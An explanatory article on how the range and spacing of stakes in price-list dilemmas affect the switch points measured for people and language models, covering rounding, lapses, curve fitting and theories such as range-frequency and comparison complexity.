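# How the range and spacing of stakes move a language model's switch point in price-list dilemmas

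## Graded dilemmas, price lists and switch points

In a graded dilemma, a researcher repeats the same choice between two values, changing only the stake on one side, which rises each time. The stake may be dollars lost, people helped or minutes spent waiting. A respondent tends to pick one option at low stakes and the other at high stakes, and the stake at which the choice changes is the switch point. If a person would break a promise to save a stranger $700 but not to save them $600, the switch point lies between those amounts, which is roughly what the promise is worth to that person. Researchers now put such dilemmas to large language models and interpret the switch point as the rate at which the model trades one value against the other.

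The form comes from experimental economics, where researchers call the ordered set of choices a multiple price list, or simply a price list.

### The price list in human experiments

Echenique and Prasad (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Active Learning*, explain the standard case through an experimenter, Alice, and her subject, Bob. Alice offers Bob a coin flip that pays $1 or nothing, or else a sure amount *x* that starts close to zero. Bob takes the coin flip. Alice raises *x* a little and asks again, and she goes on until *x* is close to $1. The coin flip is the fixed option; the sure amount improves from row to row, and at some row Bob goes over to it. That row gives his certainty equivalent, the sure amount he values the same as the gamble. If Bob's utility for money has the form *x*^σ, Alice can then solve

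*x*^σ = ½ · 0^σ + ½ · 1^σ = ½

for σ, which measures his attitude to risk. A switch at 50 cents gives σ = 1, a Bob who cares only about the average payoff. A switch at 25 cents gives σ = 0.5, a cautious Bob who would give up half the average payoff for certainty. At the end Alice draws one row at random and pays him according to his choice on that row, so that every answer may cost him something. Echenique and Prasad trace the format to work that Binswanger published in 1981, and credit Holt and Laury with making it popular in 2002.

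A price list can also set one person's benefit against another's. In one list from *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026), the fixed option gives somebody else a 50% chance of $37, and the alternative gives the participant a sure sum that rises from $0 in steps of $1. The switch point gives an exchange rate, which is the amount of one value that a respondent accepts in return for a unit of another. In this list, it shows how many dollars the participant must receive to give up the other person's gamble.

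The researcher observes the switch point but never the indifference point, the stake at which the respondent would value both options equally. If a respondent refuses at $600 and accepts at $700, their indifference point lies somewhere between the two. Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2006), in *Elicitation using multiple price list formats*, count this imprecision among the format's two main disadvantages. The other is that the list may be open to framing effects, although they conclude that a suitable design can control for them.

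### The same form with language models

Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, carried the economists' list over almost unchanged. Their models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount that took eleven values from 5 to 15 tokens. A language model can answer the same row many times with no memory of having met it before, so the researchers put each row to it 50 times and recorded how often it took the sure amount. They then fitted a logistic curve,

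Pr(sure | *u*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁*u*)),

where *u* is the sure amount's position between the bottom of the list (0) and the top (1). The curve crosses 50% at *u* = −β₀/β₁, and that crossing serves as the switch point. A single human respondent changes sides at a row; a model that answers with some randomness changes sides over a stretch of rows, and the 50% crossing marks the centre of the stretch.

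Price lists can also be used to study value conflicts. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) asked six models to decide, as a user's assistant, whether to accept money in return for some discomfort to the user, such as a longer wait before an appointment. The offers ran from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps spaced by a constant ratio, and each prompt contained one offer. For an hour's wait, acceptance reached 50% at €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since superseded. Some questions gave no switch point because the model's choice didn't change within the range of offers. Mixtral 8x22B refused even €1,000 for an electric shock at half the user's pain tolerance, and it tended to accept any sum for an hour's delay to a food delivery.

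*A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), a study of how sellers influence AI shopping assistants, excludes such cases from its ranking, which covers only models whose choices cross 50% somewhere in the range of prices offered. This is sensible because we could learn very little about what a model values from a switch point estimated on a nearly flat curve. In a control test with two identical products, for example, the model Nova Micro picked the more expensive one between 37% and 50% of the time at every price gap from 2% to 80%.

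### Three lists for one dilemma

Suppose a user has told an AI assistant something in confidence. The assistant can keep the confidence, or break it to spare a stranger a loss of *X* dollars. Keeping it is the fixed option, while breaking it averts a larger loss in each successive row. Here are three nine-row lists that a researcher might use, with the answers of a respondent whose indifference point is $650 and who never makes a mistake.

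| List | Stakes in dollars, rows 1 to 9 | Middle row (row 5) | First row at which the respondent breaks the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 200, 300, 400, 500, 600, 700, 800, 900 | $500 | Row 7 ($700) |
| B | 100, 300, 500, 700, 900, 1,100, 1,300, 1,500, 1,700 | $900 | Row 4 ($700) |
| C | 100, 132, 173, 228, 300, 395, 520, 684, 900 | $300 | Row 8 ($684) |

Lists A and B differ in span, the distance from the lowest stake to the highest, which is $800 on list A and $1,600 on list B. Both have nine rows with equal steps between them, so the steps on list B are twice as wide. Lists A and C have the same lowest and highest stakes and the same number of rows. They differ only in spacing, the way the stakes are distributed between the ends. The stakes on list A rise by equal amounts, while each stake on list C is about 1.32 times the one before, so more than half of list C's rows are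 at or below $300.

The respondent's preference is the same throughout, so they switch at or near $700 each time, even though the row at which they switch moves from the seventh to the fourth to the eighth. Someone who simply switched at the middle row would choose row 5 every time, at $500, $900 and $300. Real respondents may fall between the two. Economists call a tendency to switch nearer the middle of a list than the indifference point warrants a compromise effect, referred to here as a pull to the middle.

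The stake in a list's middle row can differ from the range midpoint, which is halfway between the lowest and highest stakes. Lists A and C both have a range midpoint of $500, but the middle row of list C is $300. The gap is far wider in the list that Cedro and colleagues used, where the middle offers are close to €10 and the range midpoint is about €500.

### Joint lists, single rows and named switches

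A researcher can present list A to a model in three ways. In joint presentation, all nine rows appear in one prompt and the model answers each one. In separate presentation, each row goes into a fresh prompt that contains none of the other rows or answers, and the researcher assembles the list afterwards. In the third method, the researcher shows or describes the list and asks the model to name the row, or the dollar amount, at which it would first break the confidence.

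Researchers often use versions of this last method with people, since they save time and guarantee a single switch. Agranov and colleagues had participants click once, and the computer filled in the rows above and below. Beauchamp, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Controlling for the Compromise Effect When Estimating Risk Preference Parameters*, used a similar procedure on lists of seven rows. They warned that it might draw people towards the middle, so they kept the words "switch" and "middle" out of their instructions. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) discuss how an AI agent might learn its user's attitude to risk in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*. They mention a slider on which the user sets the switch point directly, and worry that the order and range of a list will anchor the answers. Forcing a single switch also hides inconsistency. Freeman, Halevy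 and Kneeland (2018), in *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, let people switch as often as they liked, and 43 of the 47 who faced only their first list in its standard form switched once.

Economists have usually assumed that people answer each row of a price list as if it were the only one. Freeman and colleagues tested this isolation assumption by giving some participants a single choice between a certain $3 and an 80% chance of $4, and giving others the same choice as line 11 of a 26-line list. The share who took the gamble was 23% when the choice appeared alone and 45% when it appeared in the list. When both options were risky, the figures were 30% and 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers attributed the effect to the payment rule, because if the experimenter pays only one randomly drawn line, choosing the "certain" $3 on line 11 no longer guarantees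 $3. That explanation has no obvious counterpart in a language model that nobody pays, so the result shows that a list can change a human choice, but not that the stakes themselves caused the change.

A language model can answer each row without any access to the others, whereas a person remembers earlier questions. Lists A and B both contain a row at $700. When the researcher presents each row separately, the prompt for that row is identical whether the list ends at $900 or $1,700, so the model can't tell which list it came from. The range still determines which stakes the researcher tests, so random error and rounding can shift the estimated switch point even if the model's behaviour doesn't change. But the range can change the model's choices only if the other rows appear in the prompt or earlier in the conversation, or if the model infers them.

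A model's judgement of a fixed amount of money can depend heavily on which other amounts are in its context. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate how winning or losing sums between £0.20 and £12 would feel. They presented each sum in its own prompt, then each sum with the model's earlier ratings in context, then all the sums in one prompt. They fitted a power curve to the ratings, whose exponent is 1 when ratings rise in proportion to money and close to 0 when a small sum already gets nearly the full rating. For the two models tested in all three conditions, the exponent was about 0.16 to 0.20 for sums rated alone, 0.34 to 0.56 with earlier ratings in context, and 0.87 to 0.98 for sums rated together. These are ratings of feeling, and the same models' choices did not reliably follow them, so a switch point need not move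 in the same way.

It is harder to rule out that a model infers the range of rows it hasn't seen. In Echenique and Prasad's human example, Alice stops raising her offer as soon as Bob accepts, so Bob has a reason to hold out past his true indifference point in the expectation of better offers. A model might pick up similar hints from a prompt's wording. Mikaelson and colleagues present items singly so that the range of options cannot serve as a reference. Yet the prompt for their dollar gambles begins by mentioning "a set of sure options", and the sure amounts ran between the gamble's low and high payoffs, which every prompt states. A model could in principle work out both ends of the list from a single row. It could infer less from the confidence dilemma, because nothing in it fixes a largest possible loss.

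### A longer list and a larger dilemma

The dollar experiment by Mikaelson and colleagues multiplied every amount in the problem by the same factor, which is easy to confuse with changing the span. The smallest gamble paid either $5 or $15, an average of $10, and was compared with 41 sure amounts spaced evenly between $5 and $15. The largest had an average payoff of $10 million, with its outcomes and sure amounts scaled to match. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave up roughly 5% of the average payoff for certainty at the smallest stakes and roughly 15% at the largest. Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every scale.

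The first two models' drift should not be attributed to the list, because the gamble grew along with the sure amounts. A respondent may sensibly be more careful with millions of dollars than with tens, so the indifference point itself can move in such a design. When only the span changes, the fixed option stays the same and the indifference point has no such reason to move. In the running example, doubling every stake on list A while leaving the confidence unchanged would be a change of list, because the other side of the dilemma contains no dollar amount to double.

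### What an exchange rate describes

Researchers ask a model about the confidence at nine stakes so that they can report a result such as "this model gives up a confidence to avert a loss of about $650". That figure can depend on the list as well as the model, though readers will take it as a fact about the model alone. Suppose the model's indifference point is $650, but it aims halfway between that point and the list's middle row. Its threshold becomes $575 on list A, $775 on list B and $475 on list C, and it first breaks the confidence at $600, $900 and $520. Three researchers using different lists could then publish three different figures for the same model and the same secret. Keeping to one list would not fix this. Two models with indifference points of $300 and $700 would have thresholds of $400 and $600 on list A, which preserves their order but halves the difference between them.

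An exchange rate also presupposes that the model weighs the two values consistently. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested this with pairs of moral violations, checking whether a model's choice probabilities could have come from any process that ranks the values involved. Most sets of choices yielded only weak or unstable orderings. Pooling a model's answers produced a consistent ranking, but it matched none of the individual sets.

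## Shifts that arithmetic and random error produce on their own

A switch point can move from one list to another while the respondent's preference stays the same. Part of this movement is arithmetic, because a researcher can only place the indifference point between two rows of the list, and can't place it at all if it lies beyond the last row. Random mistakes also shift the average estimate towards the middle of the list. A researcher who suspects that the stakes changed a model's choices has to allow for these effects first.

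### Rounding between rows

The respondent in the running example is indifferent at $650. On list A they keep the confidence at $600 and break it at $700, so a researcher who reports the middle of that interval gets $650. On list B the interval runs from $500 to $700, so the estimate is $600. On list C it runs from $520 to $684. The stakes on that list rise by a constant ratio, so the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, √(520 × 684), or about $596.

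List A gives the right answer by luck, because $650 is halfway between two rows. A respondent with an indifference point of $610 would also score $650. The error can be as large as half the gap between rows, or $50 on list A and $100 on list B. On list C, the gaps widen from $32 at the bottom to $216 at the top. These errors tend to cancel across many respondents with different indifference points, but not for one model answering one dilemma.

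The reporting convention can affect the switch point as much as the list does. Reporting the first stake at which the respondent breaks the confidence gives $700, $700 and $684 for the three lists, while reporting the last stake at which they keep it gives $600, $500 and $520.

Mikaelson and colleagues had models choose between a gamble worth 10 tokens on average and sure amounts that rose in steps of one token. A model that chose only by the average should have a certainty equivalent of 10, yet GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and several others scored 9.5 when choosing for themselves, which the researchers treat as risk neutral. The difference probably arises because the two options are worth the same at a sure 10 tokens. If a model takes the gamble at 9 and the sure amount at 10, the fitted curve crosses 50% halfway between them. The 95% interval for these models ran from 9.02 to 9.98, almost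 the whole gap between the two rows. Asking about each row more often would not narrow it, so the researchers would need to add rows between 9 and 10.

The same model would get a different score if the list used different sure amounts. With 5, 7.5, 10, 12.5 and 15 tokens, it would switch between 7.5 and 10 and score 8.75, which looks like clear caution. With 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15 tokens, there would be no tie, and it would score exactly 10.

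### Respondents who never switch

If a respondent keeps the confidence on every row of list A, the researcher learns only that their indifference point is above $900. How the researcher handles that respondent can change the result considerably. Suppose three respondents have indifference points of $350, $650 and $1,200, an average of $733. List B covers all three, and its estimates of $400, $600 and $1,200 happen to have the same average. On list A the third respondent never switches. The average falls to $633 if the researcher enters them at the top stake of $900, and to $500 if the researcher leaves them out. The median is safer because the researcher needs to know only that the third respondent is above the other two.

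Mikaelson and colleagues move any fitted crossing that falls outside the list to the nearer end. In one set of dollar gambles, which paid either nothing or twice the average, Qwen3 8B chose the sure amount on every row, including the lowest. Its estimate was therefore the lowest amount the researchers had chosen to list. They excluded such estimates when fitting each model's baseline, which left Qwen3 8B without a baseline.

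### One delay questionnaire, two sets of discount rates

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, measured the patience of two small models twice, once with a standard questionnaire and once by searching for the point at which each answer changed. The questionnaire, which the psychologist Kirby and colleagues developed, has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. It assumes that a sum *A* after a delay of *D* days is worth

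*V* = *A* / (1 + *rD*)

today, where *r* is the discount rate and a higher *r* means less patience. A person indifferent between $31 today and $85 in seven days has *r* = (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.249. The score is the value of *r* that agrees with the largest number of the 27 answers.

The researchers held today's sum and the delay fixed and searched for the flip point by varying the later sum, which could rise to 20 times today's sum. They used bisection, so each question halved the range in which the flip point could lie, for up to 20 questions. The models answered with a single word, once as an adult with a stable job and once as a patient in treatment for heroin use. The researchers included the patient role because Kirby's patients had discounted the future about twice as steeply as other people.

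| Model and role | *r* from questionnaire | Items with a flip point | Median *r* from search | Mean *r* from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, stable job | 0.0025 | 26 of 27 | 0.018 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B, heroin patient | 0.0041 | 24 of 27 | 0.033 | 0.088 |
| Qwen3-8B, stable job | 0.0016 | 8 of 27 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-8B, heroin patient | 0.0025 | 9 of 27 | 0.002 | 0.039 |

Kirby's human controls had a discount rate of about 0.013. In the stable-job role, the two models are five to eight times more patient than the controls on the questionnaire, but their median rates on the search make them less patient than the controls. The role also makes the larger model less patient on the questionnaire but more patient on the search.

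These results conflict less than they appear to. Waiting for the $85 shows only that a respondent's rate for that choice is below 0.249, which is about 19 times the human controls' rate. Each of the other answers also gives only an upper or lower bound. If a model's flip points vary widely between items, its 27 answers can fit one low rate well even though many of the flip points imply much higher rates. The fit was 89% and 93% for the two models in the stable-job role. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that the models lack a coherent underlying preference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the range of sums, because the search also changed the scoring.

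The search also stops at 20 times today's sum, which corresponds to *r* = 19/*D*, or 2.7 for a delay of 7 days but only 0.12 for 160 days. A consistent respondent with a rate of 0.5 would therefore have a flip point on the shorter delay but none on the longer one. The averages in the table cover only the items where the search found a flip point, so they leave out the most impatient answers. When Qwen3-4B reasoned before answering in the stable-job role, it often refused even 20 times the money, and the number of items with a flip point fell from 26 to 10. The mean rate also fell, from 0.076 to 0.043, which made the model look more patient although it had become less willing to wait. The median, however, rose to 0.037.

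A search may also find no flip point because the model already chooses to wait at the lowest delayed amount. In the heroin-patient role, Qwen3-8B chose to wait 117 days for $54 when it could have had $54 at once, so a search upwards from $54 would find no flip point.

### How random lapses imitate a pull to the middle

A lapse is a choice on one row that does not follow from the respondent's preference. In one of the delay trials, Qwen3-4B wrote that it would prefer $14 today and then gave "later" as its answer. Suppose such slips are equally likely on every row. If a respondent with no lapses would break the confidence on *k* of *n* rows, and each answer flips with probability *e*, the expected number becomes

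(1 − *e*)*k* + *e*(*n* − *k*).

The first term counts the rows where the respondent breaks the confidence as intended, and the second counts the rows where they do so by mistake. The table shows the formula's results for the running example with a lapse rate of 10%, with the number of rows converted back into a stake.

| List | Rows with confidence broken, no lapses | Expected rows, 10% lapses | Estimate, no lapses | Estimate, 10% lapses |
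|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3.3 | $650 | $620 |
| B | 6 | 5.7 | $600 | $660 |
| C | 2 | 2.5 | $596 | about $520 |

Each estimate has moved towards the middle row of its list, at $500, $900 and $300. This happens because the respondent keeps the confidence on six rows of list A and breaks it on three, so there are twice as many chances to break it by mistake as to keep it by mistake. Subtracting *n*/2 from the formula gives (1 − 2*e*)(*k* − *n*/2), so lapses shrink the estimate's distance from the middle of the list by a fraction 2*e*, or a fifth when the lapse rate is 10%.

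A respondent who never lapsed but deliberately aimed a fifth of the way towards the middle row would produce the same average. On list A, a lapse rate of 25% would give an average of $575, the same as the threshold of the respondent in the previous section who aimed halfway between $650 and the middle row. So a difference in switch points between lists is not enough on its own to establish a compromise effect.

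Random mistakes shift the switch point when they occur on rows where the respondent's preference is clear. Mistakes confined to rows near the indifference point shift it much less, because they fall about equally on either side of that point and mostly cancel.

Lapses draw estimates towards the middle row of a price list, which can differ from the midpoint of its range when the steps are uneven. Researchers often use price lists to measure patience. In *Twin-2K-500*, for instance, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave 2,058 Americans three lists for discounting and three for present bias, a special preference for immediate rewards. Suppose each row of a list offers a choice between $10 later and one of these sums today: $5, 6, 7, 8, 8.50, 9, 9.25, 9.50, 9.75, 10 and 11. Lapses would draw the estimate towards the middle row, $9, rather than the range midpoint, $8.

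Someone who is indifferent at $8.30 accepts the money today on the top seven rows, which gives an estimate of $8.25. With 10% lapses, the expected number of accepted rows falls to 6.7 and the estimate rises to $8.40, away from the range midpoint and towards the middle row.

The same shift in rows can also change the estimate by very different amounts of money. For an impatient person who is indifferent at $7.60, lapses move the switch half a row up the list, from $7.50 to $8, a change of 50 cents. For a more patient person who is indifferent at $9.60, they move it half a row down, from about $9.63 to $9.50, a change of about 13 cents, because the rows are closer together near the top.

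### Respondents who switch more than once

A single lapse away from the true switch point makes a respondent switch more than once. If the respondent on list A breaks the confidence by mistake at $200, they switch back to keeping it at $300 and then to breaking it again at $700. With independent lapses on 10% of rows, about 52% of respondents with this preference would switch more than once on list A. Nearly all of the people whom Freeman and colleagues allowed to switch more than once switched only once, which suggests that people who see a whole list rarely lapse like this. A model that answers each row in a fresh prompt can't check one answer against another.

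Researchers have several ways to turn a pattern with several switches into one number. Counting the rows on which the respondent chose each option gives the results in the table above. Taking the first switch gives a different error, which shifts estimates towards the bottom of the list and grows when the researcher adds rows there. On list A, the chance that a mistaken switch comes before the $700 row is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. It is 27% on list B, which has three rows before the true switch, and 52% on list C, which has seven.

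Bisection hides mistaken answers because it never retests a range it has ruled out. A search for a $650 indifference point between $100 and $900 starts at $500. If the respondent agrees to break the confidence there by mistake, the search continues below $500, gets a correct refusal every time, and closes in on $500, the midpoint of the range. Rios-Sialer and colleagues give an example of how little a flip point found by bisection may mean. Offered $47 today or a larger sum in 160 days, Qwen3-4B took the $47 when the later sum was $924 and waited when it was $925, yet its written reasoning supported taking the money today both times. The researchers always used the model's most probable next word, so repeating the questions would have produced the same flip.

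Mikaelson and colleagues, who have many answers for each row, check whether a model takes the sure amount more often as that amount rises, and they withhold the estimate if it does not. This rule removed the largest apparent shift in their token experiment, a change of about four tokens in Qwen3 8B's certainty equivalent. It avoids meaningless estimates, but it also limits the results to the models and questions that pass the check.

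### Fitting a curve to dollars or to log dollars

A logistic curve uses all the answers, but the researcher has to choose the scale for the stakes. The steps from $100 to $200 and from $800 to $900 are equal in dollars, but in log dollars the first is about six times as long, because it doubles the stake while the second raises it by an eighth. Mikaelson and colleagues fitted their curves to the sure amounts on the ordinary scale, which suits a list with equal steps.

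Fitting the curve in dollars or log dollars gives nearly the same crossing if the respondent makes no mistakes. On list A, the crossing would be halfway between $600 and $700, which is $650 in dollars and $648 in log dollars. The scale matters more if the respondent makes occasional mistakes. If it breaks the confidence 10% of the time on each of the first six rows and 90% of the time on each of the last three, the best-fitting curve crosses 50% at about $629 in dollars and about $604 in log dollars. Counting rows gives $620. The log scale puts the $100 and $200 rows far from the rest, so occasional mistakes there flatten the curve and lower the crossing.

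Neither fit recovers $650, because the error rate in a two-parameter logistic curve approaches zero far from the switch point. Adding a third parameter for a constant lapse rate would fix that in this example. The analyst would still have to choose a scale, which means assuming either that a respondent's uncertainty is constant in dollars or that it grows in proportion to the stake.

### Different amounts of noise in lists and single choices

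Comparisons between a list and a single choice face a related difficulty, since people may answer one more erratically than the other. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) use the basic condition that a person with a stable preference for the safer option should choose it more than half the time under both methods, though the two percentages need not match. In Freeman and colleagues' experiment, most people took the certain $3 under both methods, but the majority was smaller in the list. People with identical, stable preferences could produce that gap if they answered the list more erratically.

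O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 earlier human experiments, some comparing single choices with lists and others comparing choices with stated values. Even under their strictest assumptions about noise and differences between people, only 20% of the experiments gave results statistically incompatible with stable preferences. The share is low partly because such comparisons are weak tests. In other data, where the same people gave both kinds of answer, the researchers rejected stable preferences in roughly 80% of 84 groupings, assuming normally distributed preferences and errors. Single choices implied more caution in about half the groupings and valuations did in the other half, so the differences had no consistent direction overall.

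## Theories of how a list could change a choice

Rounding and lapses can move a switch point even if the respondent ignores the rest of the list. Psychologists and economists have also proposed several ways the other stakes could change the choice itself. They developed these theories to explain how people judge wages, choose products and value gambles, so applying them to the confidence dilemma requires extra assumptions. The theories differ on which feature of a list matters, so comparing results from lists A, B and C can distinguish some of them.

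### Range and rank

The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory in 1965. On his account, people judge how large something is by its place among the things they compare it with, and two kinds of place count. One is the range value *R*, the item's position between the lowest and highest. The other is the frequency value *F*, its rank. For the *i*th of *n* stakes in rising order,

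*R* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*₁) / (*x*ₙ − *x*₁) and *F* = (*i* − 1) / (*n* − 1).

The judged size is a weighted average of the two:

*J* = *wR* + (1 − *w*)*F*.

Brown and Matthews write in *Decision by sampling and memory distinctiveness* that researchers often estimate *w* at about 0.5 for judgements of physical quantities. Their own fits to people's satisfaction with hypothetical wages gave 0.32 and 0.43.

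The formula gives a judgement of size, so predicting a choice also requires a rule that turns the judgement into a decision. Suppose a respondent breaks the confidence once *J*, the judged size of the stranger's loss, reaches 0.6. The amounts on lists A and B are evenly spaced, so *R* and *F* are equal on every row and *J* is the same whatever the value of *w*. *J* first passes 0.6 on row 6, where it is 5/8, or 0.625. The respondent therefore switches at $600 on list A and $1,100 on list B. Such a respondent has no dollar value for the confidence and keeps it until the loss looks large relative to the other losses on the list.

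On list C the two values come apart, because most of the stakes are near the bottom.

| Row of list C | Stake | *R* | *F* | *J* with *w* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $300 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 6 | $395 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 7 | $520 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 8 | $684 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

With equal weights on range and rank, the respondent first breaks the confidence at $520. A respondent who used only the range (*w* = 1) would wait until $684, and one who used only rank (*w* = 0) would switch at $395. A researcher can distinguish these three respondents by changing the spacing, but not by changing the span while keeping the steps equal.

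The theory makes no prediction when a respondent sees one row and no other amounts. A lone stake of $700 is both the lowest and the highest, so both formulas divide zero by zero. For the theory to apply, the respondent would have to supply the comparison amounts from memory.

### Comparison with remembered amounts

Stewart, Chater and Brown (2006), in *Decision by sampling*, made memory the centre of their theory. They assume that people have no internal scale for money, time or probability. A person can only tell whether one amount is larger or smaller than another, and judges an amount by comparing it with a small sample of others, some from the current situation and some from memory. Its value is its relative rank,

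*r* = (*R* − 1) / (*N* − 1),

where *R* now stands for the amount's rank from the bottom in a sample of *N*. This is Parducci's frequency value with remembered amounts added to the ones on offer.

The theory explains some familiar features of human choice by the amounts people encounter in daily life. Stewart and colleagues examined a year of payments into accounts at a British bank and found many small credits and few large ones. A £1,000 credit therefore outranks fewer than twice as many others as a £500 credit does, so under the theory it has less than twice the value. Economists usually call this pattern the diminishing utility of money.

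Memory also limits how far a list can move the switch. Suppose a respondent remembers losses of $20, $50, $150, $250, $450, $650, $1,200 and $5,000, and ranks each stake among those eight and the other rows of the list. With the criterion still at 0.6, the respondent first switches at $600 on list A, $900 on list B and $520 on list C, compared with $600, $1,100 and $395 without the memories. When the stakes are presented separately, the respondent ranks each one only against the memories, so any stake above $450 passes the criterion. The first switches are then at $500, $500 and $520, which differ only because the lists have different rows.

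These figures assume that the respondent draws on the same memories each time. *A Preregistered Falsification Test of the Decision by Sampling Model* gives the usual reason to doubt this, which is that recently seen amounts are more likely to enter the sample. Someone who has just seen small amounts would judge a moderate one to be larger than they otherwise would.

A theory that uses only rank ought to predict a switch at $395 on list C, but a switch at $520 or $684 would not necessarily be evidence for Parducci's range value. Brown and Matthews show how a person who uses only rank can seem to be using the range. In their example, the wages are 5, 10, 15, 20, 23, 24 and 25. The wage of 20 has three wages below it and three above, so its relative rank is 0.5, while its range value is 0.75. But the three higher wages are close together and easy to confuse. If each comes to mind only half the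 time, the relative rank of 20 rises to 3/4.5, or 0.67, which is closer to its range value.

The same thing could happen on list C, where the low stakes are crowded. If each of the six lowest comes to mind half the time and the two highest always do, the stake of $520 scores 3/(3 + 2), or 0.6. The respondent then switches at $520, as would one who gives range and rank equal weight. When Brown and Matthews fitted Parducci's formula to the output of a model that used rank alone, the estimated *w* was 0 if the model could tell all the items apart and 0.95 if it confused neighbouring ones. So a fitted *w* can summarise a respondent's behaviour without showing what process produced it.

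Stewart and colleagues note that in studies of prices and wages, people typically give more weight to rank when they see all the amounts together. Showing all the stakes together should therefore bring the switch on list C closer to $395 than showing them one at a time.

### The middle as the easiest choice to defend

A respondent might also choose the middle of a list because it is the middle. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, argued that people who are unsure of their preferences look for the option with the best reasons behind it. He considered shoppers choosing between products that trade one feature against another, such as quality against price. If a shop sells brands B and C and then adds a more extreme brand, D, beyond C, C becomes the middle option. Shoppers who can't decide which feature matters more can now defend C as a combination of both, and Simonson predicted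 that C would gain customers relative to B.

He expected the effect to be stronger among people who must justify their choice to somebody else. They are usually less certain of that person's preferences than of their own, and the middle option is safer because it limits how wrong they can be. He also noted two things that could weaken the effect. A new brand tends to take customers from the brand most like it, and a compromise can be harder to defend because it is not the best option on either feature.

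Each row of a price list offers only two options, so no single row has a middle one. The argument about middle options applies if the respondent treats the whole list as one choice among possible switch points. This is most natural when the researcher asks the respondent to name a row, less natural when the respondent answers the full list row by row, and impossible when the researcher presents each row separately.

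On list C, Simonson's two reasons for choosing the middle option favor different stakes. Row 5, at $300, is the easiest to defend as "the middle one." But a respondent who wants to limit the largest possible error in dollars should aim for the midpoint of the range, $500, where the error is at most $400. At $300, it could be as large as $600. A compromise effect on an unevenly spaced list might therefore favor the middle row or the middle dollar amount, depending on which reason the respondent had in mind.

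### Hard comparisons

Other economists start from the difficulty of the comparison. In research by Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber (2023), and in related models, people who are unsure what something is worth give answers too close to some intermediate value. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, try to explain how strong this tendency will be and where the intermediate value comes from.

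Their respondent doesn't know exactly what options *x* and *y* are worth and receives only a noisy signal about which is better:

*s* = sgn(*v*ₓ − *v*ᵧ) + *ε*/√*τ*.

The first term is +1 if *x* has the higher value and −1 if *y* does. The second is random noise, which shrinks as *τ*, the ease of the comparison, grows. With only two options, the respondent follows the signal. The respondent sometimes errs but chooses the better option more than half the time, so single choices are noisy but unbiased.

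A price list gives the respondent more information, because they know for certain how the stakes compare with one another, even if they find it hard to compare the fixed option with any of them. If they have no idea where the fixed option belongs among the stakes, every position is equally likely, and their best guess is the middle. Shubatt and Yang prove that, as the comparison becomes impossible, the average switching position on a list of *n* rows approaches (*n* + 2)/2, counting from 1 for a switch before the first row to *n* + 1 for no switch. With nine rows this is 5.5, or an average of four and a half rows for each option. The estimates would be $500 on list A, $900 on list B and $300 on list C. As the comparison becomes easy, the switch moves to its correct position.

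The formula depends only on row counts, so the switch point is pulled towards the middle row even when the stakes are unevenly spaced. Lapses have the same effect on the average. Unlike lapses, a hard comparison leaves the respondent with a single switch, because they never lose track of the order of the stakes. A hard comparison can also move the median, whereas with lapses on 10% of the rows of list A, the median respondent in the running example still breaks the confidence on three rows, as intended.

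Shubatt and Yang measure the ease of a comparison by dividing the overall difference in value by the sum of the differences on each separate attribute. The result is 1 when one option is at least as good in every respect, and it falls towards 0 as the advantages on each side cancel out. If the confidence is worth $650 to the respondent, keeping it wins by 650 on loyalty and breaking it wins by *X* on money, so the ratio is

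|650 − *X*| / (650 + *X*).

The score is 0.73 at $100, 0.04 at $600 and 0.16 at $900. On list A, every stake from $500 upwards scores below 0.2, whereas a choice between two sure sums of money always scores 1. If the theory is right, lists that set a moral value against money should be unusually open to a pull to the middle, and the respondent's inconsistency in single choices would partly predict that pull. In Shubatt and Yang's experiment with phone plans, people contradicted themselves on about 5% of repeated choices when one plan was close to being better in every respect, and more than four times as often when the trade-off was hardest.

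The theory could also explain why the span matters less on some lists than on others. A gamble that pays $23.50 or nothing is obviously worse than a sure $30. Rows above $23.50 therefore add only easy comparisons, from which the respondent learns nothing new about where the gamble belongs among the lower amounts, so the point towards which the answers drift should not move. In the confidence dilemma, no loss is large enough to make breaking the confidence better in every respect, so each row added at the top should raise that point.

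#### Reversing the currency of the list

A pull towards the middle of the list can look like an attitude to risk. For a person who cares only about the average payoff, a 10% chance of $20 is worth $2. If the list offers sure amounts from $0 to $20, the pull towards $10 could raise their switch point to $4. An economist who trusted that answer would conclude that the person treats a 10% chance as though it were 20%. Overweighting small chances and underweighting large ones is a well-known pattern called probability weighting.

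Suppose instead that the list offers different chances of winning the $20, from 0% to 100%, and the fixed option is a sure $2. The correct answer is 10%, but answers are pulled towards 50%, the middle of the list. A person who switches at 20% seems to value a 20% chance of $20 at only $2, and so to underweight small chances. The researcher draws opposite conclusions from the same preference because the list varies chances instead of dollars. Shubatt and Yang found this reversal in their experiments, and a similar one for delayed payments when they replaced a list of sums with a list of delays.

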